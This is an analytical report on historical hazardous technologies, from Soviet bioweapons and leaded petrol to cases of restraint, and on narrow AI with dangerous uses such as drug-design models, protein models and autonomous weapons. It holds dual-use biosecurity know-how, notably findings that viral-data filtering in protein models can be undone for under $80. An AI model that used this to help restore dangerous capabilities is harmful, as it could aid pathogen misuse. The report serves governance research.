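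By then the Soviet government had secretly decided to build a new programme based on genetic engineering, far larger than its existing one. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many under civilian cover.

The people in charge knew the hazards. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how a scientist caught plague from an experiment in 1937 and travelled to Moscow before he fell ill. He and two people he infected died. In the early 1970s, smallpox from an open-air weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea infected a scientist on a passing research ship, who took it home to the port of Aralsk. Zilinskas dates this to 1972 and reports five deaths, although a 2002 study he co-edited dates it to 1971 and reports three.

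After the first accident, Soviet officials moved the institute to an island. This seems to be how they usually tried to control the risks. They had vaccines for some of the diseases and ran open-air tests in a remote place. But they also produced anthrax for weapons in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people, and because the archives are closed, outsiders can't say how they justified that.

The programme's supporters pointed to a rival American programme that no longer existed. Scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg that they had to attend briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the United States was still developing biological weapons. In August 1972, American officials showed the Soviet health minister some former weapons buildings, but he complained that the visit was superficial. Seeing an empty laboratory would have done little to reassure someone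 who suspected that the work had moved elsewhere, and the convention had no inspection system that could have settled the matter.

In the late 1960s the United States fed the Soviet Union false information implying that there was a secret American biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think it may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they also conclude that Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same.

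It is less clear that the belief caused the programme. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over, even if the people below them didn't. He attributes much of the expansion to two men who had their own reasons for wanting it. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, was defending a programme that some colleagues considered useless in the nuclear age. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West. He reportedly said that the Party's leaders would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon.

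A foreign rival was useful to such people whether or not it existed. A claim that the Americans were ahead was hard to disprove, because very few officials had clearance to discuss the subject. Several former weapons scientists also thought that China was the intended target, in which case the American threat was only part of the reason for the programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they couldn't definitively establish the programme's purpose.

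On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from the military compound in Sverdlovsk and drifted south. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak from interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and weather data in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). About nine in ten of the patients they could locate had been in a 4-kilometre strip downwind of the compound. Sheep and cattle died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

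Death tolls differ slightly between sources. In 1988 Soviet doctors put the toll at 64. A government list for compensating families had 68 names. Meselson and colleagues left out three people whose tissue samples didn't support a diagnosis of anthrax and added an unidentified man, for a total of 66. They also traced 11 survivors. The escaped spores probably weighed less than a gram, and perhaps as little as a few milligrams.

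Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the civilian part of the programme, told Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. He also said that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city, which looks much too high. At a ceramics factory directly in the path of the spores, 1% to 2% of the workers fell ill. At that rate, Sverdlovsk would have had 12,000 to 24,000 cases even if everybody in the city had been exposed as heavily as the factory workers.

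Soviet secrecy misled careful outsiders as well as enemies. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to look at its early evidence, and he doubted the accident theory, according to the National Security Archive. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988) described the evidence for American charges about Sverdlovsk and other incidents as largely discredited. Meselson's team could investigate on site only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Some Russians still rejected the accident explanation years later. Petrov, Supotnitskiy and Ve (2001), in *Biological Subversive Activity in the Urals*, blamed anthrax strains from South Africa and North America.

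The accident didn't stop the programme. The Soviet government closed the Sverdlovsk production plant and moved the work to Kazakhstan, much as it had moved the plague researchers to their island 40 years earlier. President Yeltsin ordered the programme to end in 1992, but Zilinskas suspects that parts of it survived.

### Leaded petrol

General Motors decided to put lead in petrol with no enemy state involved. In December 1921, its engineer Thomas Midgley discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when some of the fuel explodes at the wrong moment. Knocking had prevented carmakers from building more powerful and efficient engines. The company began selling leaded petrol in Ohio in February 1923.

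Everyone involved knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1922, a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned that leaded exhaust could be a serious threat to public health. When the surgeon general, Hugh Cumming, asked about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered the matter seriously but had no experimental data. He expected the amount of lead in an ordinary street to be too small to detect. Within weeks he was taking time off to recover from lead poisoning.

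In October 1924, five workers died and about 35 others fell ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive. Some of them hallucinated and became violent. By the following spring, at least 15 people had died at this plant and two other sites. New York City and several other places banned leaded gasoline. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell it, suspended sales in May 1925.

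Cumming held a conference in Washington that month. *A "Gift of God"?* (1985), by the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, describes the conference and takes its title from what an Ethyl executive called the additive there. The industry argued that the deaths had been a manufacturing problem. It said that companies could make the concentrated additive safely with better equipment and stricter rules, and that the petrol that reached drivers contained very little of it. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who worked for the industry, said the companies would stop selling the additive if anyone proved that it harmed the public.

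Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, replied that a company might control conditions inside a factory but not across a whole country. The industry had good reason to think it could protect its workers, and it did reduce the deaths, but that was no evidence that it could control the exhaust from millions of vehicles. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that the fuel would be almost everywhere before the public noticed.

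Cumming appointed a committee of experts, who examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, in about seven months. In January 1926 they reported no good grounds for prohibiting leaded petrol, as long as regulations governed its use. Drivers exposed for about two years showed no definite signs of having absorbed lead. But even if all 252 men had been exposed and healthy, by the arithmetic for clean records the poisoning rate could have been as high as 1.2%, and two years is a short time for a poison that builds up in the body. The committee knew about these limits, warned that wider use might produce different results, and asked for further studies, but the government didn't fund them. Sales resumed that year, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research on the fuel's safety.

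Substitutes existed, though historians and engineers disagree about how good they were. Alcohol and benzene also reduce knocking, and Midgley had himself promoted alcohol as a fuel. By 1925 he was telling chemists that only tetraethyl lead would work. The historian William Kovarik considers this misleading and argues that alcohol blends were a practical alternative that the company had tested. But one part of the lead additive was enough for more than a thousand parts of petrol, while a useful alcohol blend needed 10% or more, which would have been expensive to produce for the whole country. The company also had patents on the lead additive and couldn't patent ordinary alcohol.

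Competition affected how quickly the companies moved. Kovarik quotes a DuPont executive who wanted colleagues to treat building an additive plant like a war order, because each day saved was a day's advantage over possible competition. That competition was hypothetical, since patents protected the product. Standard Oil then built its own plant using a cheaper process, and DuPont engineers who saw it shortly before the deaths in 1924 were shocked by how dangerous it was. The rush probably contributed to workers' deaths. But competition isn't needed to explain why the companies resumed sales in 1926. They owned a profitable product, and nearly all of the remaining harm would fall on strangers, who would have had great difficulty proving what had made them ill.

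The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that lead, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Such estimates depend on assumptions about how childhood exposure affects intelligence, but few researchers doubt that the harm was enormous.

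### What drove each decision

Knowing the danger did not stop any of the four projects, but the people who went ahead had very different grounds for confidence. The atmosphere calculation addressed the exact disaster feared. The petrol companies offered evidence about factories, although the question was about streets. Soviet officials relied mostly on distance and secrecy.

The rivals differed from case to case as much as the safety arguments did. Only the hydrogen bomb's supporters were right about what their rival was doing. The atomic bomb and the Soviet programme also gained new supporters and purposes, which kept them going whether or not the original rival remained.

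| Case | The feared rival | Mechanism the case supports |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Germany, which had a real but much weaker programme | Fear of a rival can start a project, and new aims and money already spent can keep it going |
| Hydrogen bomb | The Soviet Union, which was building one too | A government builds when it doubts that its rival will follow its restraint |
| Soviet biological weapons | The United States, which had stopped | Secrecy lets a false belief about a rival survive, and insiders can use it to win support |
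| Leaded petrol | Possible commercial competitors | Private profit is enough when the harm falls on other people and critics have to prove it |

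## Hazardous technologies that were limited or abandoned

Several researchers have collected cases in which someone could apparently have gained from a technology but held back. The best cases disprove the claim that competitors build whatever gives them an advantage, but many of the others are weaker evidence than they look.

### Lists of restraint

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists about ten areas in which concern about safety or ethics seems to have drastically slowed progress. They include nuclear power, human cloning and much medical research. Hardly any country has tried to genetically modify people, for example, although no worldwide treaty forbids it and it might make a country more competitive. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people usually think. The list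 is informal, and she wonders whether nuclear, biological and chemical weapons belong on it, since they may not be useful anyway.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped found, applies a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of ethical concerns or harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose promising ones to study. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these estimates for the three cases they have investigated.

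| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents, and local opposition that grew into national movements |
| Trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards get blamed for harm but not for delay |

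Rick Korzekwa, who draws lessons from the three studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, thinks the biggest uncertainty is who would have received this value. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but its maker wouldn't necessarily have earned much more. The break-even rule counts only the developer's own gain, so a technology worth trillions to the world may give any one company only a weak incentive to develop it.

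In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas includes delays with almost any cause. For instance, English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases, but he says many need much more investigation.

Some of these cases probably don't show restraint at all. Poor batteries explain the decline of early electric cars at least as well as Maas's account, which is that buyers found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring. The United States carried out Project West Ford, which Maas says it abandoned. It launched half a billion copper needles into orbit in 1963 to improve radio communication, then lost interest as communications satellites improved. Excalibur, a proposed laser weapon powered by a nuclear explosion, might never have worked.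 AI Impacts lists it separately from the technologies that people resisted for ethical reasons.

### Why the lists give no base rate

People can also dismiss real restraint too easily. Maas points out that once a government has given up a weapon because of its dangers, others may assume it was never practical. Abandoned projects also leave few traces and are much harder to remember than failures of arms control. Most people have heard of the hydrogen bomb, but few know that Edward Teller planned one of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

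Historians may be less likely to know about hazardous technologies that people abandoned than about those they built, which would make restraint look rarer than it was. Suppose people considered 100 such technologies, built 40 and abandoned 60. If historians know about 90% of those built and 20% of those abandoned, the record contains 36 built technologies and 12 abandoned ones. People would seem to have abandoned 25% of the technologies they considered, when they actually abandoned 60%. A researcher who searches only for cases of restraint would find the 12 abandoned technologies and miss the 36 that were built.

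The true figure can also mislead. If 30 of the 60 abandoned technologies would have been useless, people gave up only 30 of the 70 that offered a real advantage, or 43%. We can't correct for either problem because nobody knows the actual numbers. The cases are more useful for learning why people stopped.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. She dropped the experiment after another scientist warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. By 1973 other researchers had shown that it was easy to join DNA from different organisms, making what is known as recombinant DNA.

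In July 1974 a group led by Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, publicly asked scientists to pause experiments that could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments involving DNA from animal viruses. About seven months later, scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether the pause should end. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, report that the participants still knew too little to estimate the dangers well, but agreed that most of the work should go ahead with containment matched to the estimated risk. The precautions ranged from lab coats to airlocks, and scientists could also use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted to postpone a few experiments they thought too dangerous for any containment then available.

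The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, but Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that private companies followed them voluntarily.

Commercial competition continued throughout. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, although both named inventors had signed the call for a pause. Several teams then raced to make human insulin in bacteria. A laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified, and kept studying the results for weeks after discovering the mistake. Genentech, a new company, won the race in 1978 by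 building an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines on natural human DNA didn't cover.

The rules therefore influenced how the competitors worked but did not stop them. In terms of the race models, this was pacing, and it required little sacrifice because nobody yet had a product to sell and everyone could expect most of the work to resume. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978, and Imperiale and Casadevall judge that the original fears were greatly overstated. Nobody could have known that in 1974, but it means that the containment never had to hold back hazards as severe as its designers had in mind.

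### States that gave up nuclear weapons

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen started one (16 according to another published summary of the paper), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. So about two thirds of the countries that considered the bomb never got it, but more than half of those that started a programme succeeded.

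The first of those figures overstates how much restraint countries showed. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons*, which uses Bleek's dataset, classes a country as considering nuclear weapons if its leaders explored whether getting them was possible and desirable. Some of those leaders may have looked at the idea briefly and found little to gain.

Lack of ability can't explain all of the abstention. By a separate count, 31 countries had developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs by 2012, but only ten of them ever built any. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that American threats of sanctions explain much of this restraint from the late 1970s onward. Countries that relied on the United States for trade or protection had a lot to lose, so they didn't start weapons programs. Those that went ahead were mostly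 isolated and cared less about sanctions. Sanctions look ineffective in the record because the United States had to impose them only on the countries they were least likely to sway.

Sanctions reduce what a country gains from the bomb, and an ally's protection reduces what it loses by abstaining, so both lower the break-even failure probability. In the earlier example, that probability was 13.6% for a developer that would lose 50 to a rival by abstaining. For a country with the same payoffs, sanctions that reduced its gain by 60 and an ally's protection that reduced its loss from abstaining to 10 would lower it to 50/1,040, or 4.8%.

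Miller finds that a civilian nuclear energy programme makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected, and makes sanctions more damaging to the country. Countries with the technical means to build a bomb are more likely to pursue one, but also more likely to stop a programme they have started, since they could resume it cheaply. The rules against proliferation discourage countries from starting a programme, but seem to make those that have already started less likely to stop. In *Delaying Doomsday*, reviewed in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Rupal Mehta argues that the United States should make weapons programmes easier to give up as well as harder to begin.

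President F. W. de Klerk revealed in 1993 that South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *South Africa Why Countries Acquire and Abandon Nuclear Bombs*. By then Cuban troops had left Angola, where South African forces had fought them, and the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the bombs had lost most of their purpose. The white minority government was also preparing to share power and may not have wanted its successors to inherit the weapons.

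Countries most often chose not to build nuclear weapons when they had a powerful protector or no nuclear-armed enemy. Sweden, which was neutral and gave up its programme in the 1960s, only partly fits this pattern. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all built the bomb, as did India and Pakistan. Nuclear history is good evidence that many capable countries will hold back, but not that the main rivals in a race will.

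### Research on more dangerous pathogens

In 2011, two teams of virologists, in the Netherlands and the United States, created forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a human pandemic. A US government advisory board asked the journals to leave out important details, in case someone misused them or repeated the work carelessly. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such research, but it was extended and lasted about a year. The board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in full in 2012.

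In response to accidents with other pathogens at government laboratories, the US government went further in October 2014 and stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more virulent in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review such proposals, but the panel examined only a handful.

A stricter policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order cut off federal money for dangerous research of this kind in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused it in the United States until officials had written new rules. They missed the 120-day deadline. Meanwhile, the NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis.

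Virologists compete for discoveries and credit, but most depend on public grants, so a government can stop much of their work by withholding money. It can't stop privately funded or foreign research that way. Deciding which experiments to stop has been harder, because a broad definition includes work that helps prevent disease and a narrow one lets researchers conclude that the rule doesn't apply to them. Since 2011 there has been a series of pauses and reviews, but no settled limit.

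### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known life uses the same form of each main building block. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody had made one by December 2024, when 38 scientists warned against it in the journal *Science*. They feared that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria and that natural predators might not control them, so infections could spread among people, animals and plants.

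The group included researchers who had been working towards mirror cells. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had stopped her own project. The group thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, and asked funders not to support creating them without strong evidence that they would be safe. It didn't object to making individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

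Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss what to do about mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on it. Researchers still disagree about where to draw the line between useful work on mirror molecules and dangerous work on mirror cells.

Mirror bacteria are an especially easy case for restraint. No company sells them, no country is close to making them, and mirror molecules offer many of the same benefits. The bacteria could also harm the laboratory that first made them. The scientists acted unusually early, but their restraint hasn't yet been tested by a rival who is about to succeed.

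### Medicines and the price of cutting corners

Drug companies compete fiercely, yet they spend years testing products before they can sell them. In a later post, *We can prevent progress*, Grace suggests that people overlook this example because they are used to how slowly the industry works. The United States tightened its drug rules in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in other countries, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

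When a product needs approval, a company can't win the race by skipping the tests. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two bitter rivals with μ = 1 and no knowledge of their capabilities each chose a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator rejected any product with a safety level below 0.9, both would choose 0.9, and the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to 10%. Each would still win half the time, so its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45, even though neither would have chosen 0.9 on its own.

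This works only if the regulator can measure safety well enough, and even good trials miss some harms. American regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, soon after a rival drug, Celebrex. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits. Liability can make a company pay for harms that appear after approval, which gives it a reason to look for them earlier. But Vioxx patients could prove that they had taken the drug, and a trial had measured its danger, while people who had breathed leaded exhaust had neither kind of evidence.

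Rules can also hold back medicines that would do more good than harm. According to Grace, from the 1970s to the 2000s the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. There was still no licensed vaccine almost 20 years after the ban ended, so the ban wasn't the only obstacle. But AI Impacts gives a general reason to expect regulators to be too cautious. Like robotaxi operators, they get more blame for harm than credit for benefits.

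Foreign competition put these rules under pressure in 2020, when Russia and China relaxed some of their own and approved COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* says that the resulting vaccines were less effective. This is weak evidence about testing, because some of the Western vaccines also used better technology. Still, Western regulators kept requiring large trials while thousands of people were dying every day. This was easier because a Russian success would have done other countries little harm, whereas governments in an arms race fear that a rival's success will harm them.

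### Conditions that made restraint easier

Several conditions recur across the cases, though no case has all of them. These conditions come from a few well-known examples, so the selection problem applies to them too.

| Condition | Where it helped | Narrow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Others can check | Nuclear programmes, which need large plants | Partly: sales are visible, but private development and use often aren't |
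| Few can build it | Mirror life | Rarely, because small teams can build many narrow systems |
| A substitute exists | Genentech's artificial gene, or an ally's nuclear protection | Often, such as a version with fewer functions |
| The expected advantage is small | Many states that considered the bomb | True of many commercial tools, but not of some military ones |
| One body controls money or sales | Pathogen research and medicines | True in regulated fields such as healthcare, but not for most software |
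| Stopping gives up no early profit | Mirror life | No, because a tool can earn money as soon as it works |

Maas thinks AI has few of the features that helped past restraint, such as a long and uncertain path to profit, a single institution in charge or strong public aversion. Narrow AI especially lacks the first two. Compliance with limits is also difficult to check. AI Impacts notes that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, but that it may be hard to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. A narrow system may not need a data centre.

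Stopping states from using a technology may take less monitoring than stopping them from developing it. The 1972 ban on biological weapons didn't stop the secret Soviet programme. Yet Imperiale and Casadevall point out that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the treaty's first 50 years. An attack is harder to hide than a laboratory, and may bring retaliation. A government that can't find out who is building a hazardous narrow AI system may still be able to punish those who use it, if the harm is visible and can be traced to them.

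A commenter on *We can prevent progress* argues that none of Grace's examples combined three obstacles to stopping the development of superintelligence: people have no concrete disaster or scientific consensus to point to, stopping would be very expensive, and many countries would have to act together quickly. Narrow tools often avoid at least two of these. Researchers could show that the sepsis model missed patients, and one country can set rules for its own hospitals. Cost is more of a problem once a tool is in use, because stopping it then damages an existing business. Another commenter noted that examples of this are rarer than examples of giving up a future benefit.

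Partial restraint is also more useful for most narrow AI than for a system that could cause a global disaster by itself. If the harm from a tool grows with the number of people using it, a rule that keeps it from nine users in ten prevents about nine tenths of the harm. AI Impacts compares this kind of harm to nuclear waste, where two power plants are about twice as bad as one. For a system that could endanger the whole world, a rule that stopped nine developers out of ten could still fail completely, because the tenth developer's system could be enough to cause the disaster.

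## Narrow AI systems with known dangerous uses

Drug-design software, models of proteins and genomes, and drones that pick their own targets are all narrow AI. People kept developing each of them after recognising that it could do serious harm, so they are the most direct test of whether known dangers stop people from building such systems.

Narrow AI systems are often easier to control than general-purpose AI because testers can check a bounded task more thoroughly. Discussions of these systems often confuse being controllable with being harmless, but operators who want to hurt people can control them too.

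### Drug design and toxic molecules

There are more than 10⁶⁰ possible molecules, according to a study that Lawfare quotes, so chemists can only ever test a tiny fraction of them. AI can pick out promising candidates and predict which ones would be poisonous, saving companies years of work on drugs that would have failed.

The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds conferences on the security risks of new technology. It invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. To prepare, the company's scientists tried a thought experiment on their own software. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and the company's head, Sean Ekins, reports that the software could propose toxic molecules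 as well as medicines. Its suggestions included known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

Nobody made any of these molecules. The researchers withheld the technical details and published the result as a warning, which King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs. The researchers also asked for better ethics training and tighter control over who can use such models. By their own account, they had never thought about misuse before the invitation, so the company was unaware of the danger when it built its model.

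Some readers thought the alarm was exaggerated. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", given how many chemical weapons already exist. This is a fair point about the size of the threat, because someone who wants to poison people doesn't need a new poison and still has to make, store and deliver whatever they choose. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for designing cancer drugs, concludes more narrowly that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a medical model, but not that the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted.

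The field continued despite the warning, as that review's subject shows, and it isn't obvious that it should have stopped. Drug designers have to know what is poisonous to avoid it, so developers can't remove the dangerous knowledge without making the medicines less safe. According to the same review, people are still working out what the experiment means for governance. The main safeguard is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is much older than the software. It has been in force since 1997 and forbids making any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether a person or a machine designed it.

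### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Biological design models learn from large collections of protein or genome sequences, much as language models learn from text. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes how they have produced working proteins that don't exist in nature and increasingly replace laboratory trial and error with predictions. A model that helps to design an antibody against influenza might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Biosecurity researchers were openly discussing this danger by May 2025, when Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*.

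Some developers had already limited the viral data used to train their models. Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. The developers evidently accepted that the danger was real and built the models anyway, with this precaution. Both models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them, so the developers couldn't rely on monitoring users or cutting off access.

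Until recently it was hard to tell how much this precaution achieved. Studies such as *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested whether further training would give Evo 2 the missing abilities, but they had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model so that they could compare the two. Their versions ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns.

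One test compared the models' predictions of how mutations would affect a protein with laboratory measurements. Unfiltered models improved with size. Models trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). The loss varied widely between viral families. In the largest model, the researchers could be confident that filtering had an effect on this test only for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and some other families showed almost no change.

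The precaution was also cheap to undo. Further training restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost only $47 to $79 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, from roughly $15 for a model about a fifth as large, so filtering may be a more serious obstacle in much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding suitable data, though most of it is public in this field. They tested one family of models, trained each version only once, and measured skill at predicting viral proteins, which falls far short of the ability to cause an outbreak.

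The filter hinders legitimate scientists who study viruses, including those who design vaccines. *ViroBench* (2026) tests DNA models on two tasks that matter in an outbreak: identifying what kind of virus a sequence comes from and predicting which hosts it infects. A model trained without data on such viruses starts at a disadvantage on these tasks. But virologists can also reverse the filter for $80, and because it is so easy to reverse, it does little harm to their work and provides little protection.

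Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data. They found some encouragement for restricting the data, because their models mostly needed data on a particular family of viruses to predict it well. They also describe a newer method that concentrates dangerous knowledge in one part of a model, so that the developer can remove that part from the public version and give the complete version to trusted users.

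Leaving out viral data was an easy restraint because it hardly affected what most customers wanted. It also limits only the developers who choose it. The original ESM-2, whose design Maiwald and colleagues copied, was trained on viral proteins, and anyone can still download it, although it is fairly poor at predicting them. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes weighing risks against benefits early in the work. For open models, this is much better than a later review because nobody can recall a model after its release.

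### What American policy requires of a weapon

Weapons are bought to cause harm, so their danger is known from the start. Militaries want autonomous weapons mainly because they could keep working where an enemy has cut communications. The US government has also argued that they could hit targets more accurately and kill fewer civilians.

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. The directive requires both kinds to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force.

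The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the human judgement can lie in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A human doesn't have to approve each attack, though people often think the directive requires it. For example, a commander might study an area, conclude that only enemy tanks are in it, and release drones that find and attack the tanks by themselves. In this report's terms, the directive lets a weapon be an agent as long as a person has made a responsible decision to use it.

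An official whose former Pentagon office rewrote the directive confirms this reading in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The directive doesn't ban any weapon, require a "human in the loop" or restrict research. The official complains that many people inside the Pentagon believed otherwise and held back for no reason. If so, this misunderstanding restrained the American military more than the policy itself did.

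The directive requires testers to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for instructions. Any change to how it operates, including one caused by machine learning, requires new testing. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons both before development and before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this when there is an urgent military need. Congress must now be told about any waiver. These requirements are several of the conditions that would justify confidence in control, and they are stricter than anything hospitals had to satisfy before using the sepsis model.

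### Jamming, speed and rivals

The war in Ukraine showed why armies want to rely less on human operators. A pilot steers an ordinary drone by radio, and jamming breaks the connection. A drone that can recognise its target can carry on without that connection. An enemy can create this pressure without having any AI, because a cheap jammer is enough to make a remotely piloted drone useless. This reason for autonomy is separate from the economic argument that people are slow, since jamming would block even an instant decision from reaching the drone.

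American military planners also worry about speed and rivals. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which draws on a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon expects to move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and a human monitors. The doctrine says that fast warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It thus gives competition as the reason to go ahead, even though it acknowledges that relying only on AI raises serious moral and legal problems.

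A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That is compatible with the doctrine, which describes the future. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials have similarly talked for years about the United States being "compelled" to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

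In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the military to adopt AI faster and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the haste in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that weaker testing could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries. An adversary might manipulate a poorly tested weapon to cause such an incident so that the host country would expel American forces. This argument for caution appeals to self-interest and is probably more persuasive to a defence ministry than an ethical one.

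On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that a proposed commander should be chosen by 7 January. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means fielding weapons that cost less to build than the enemy spends on stopping them.

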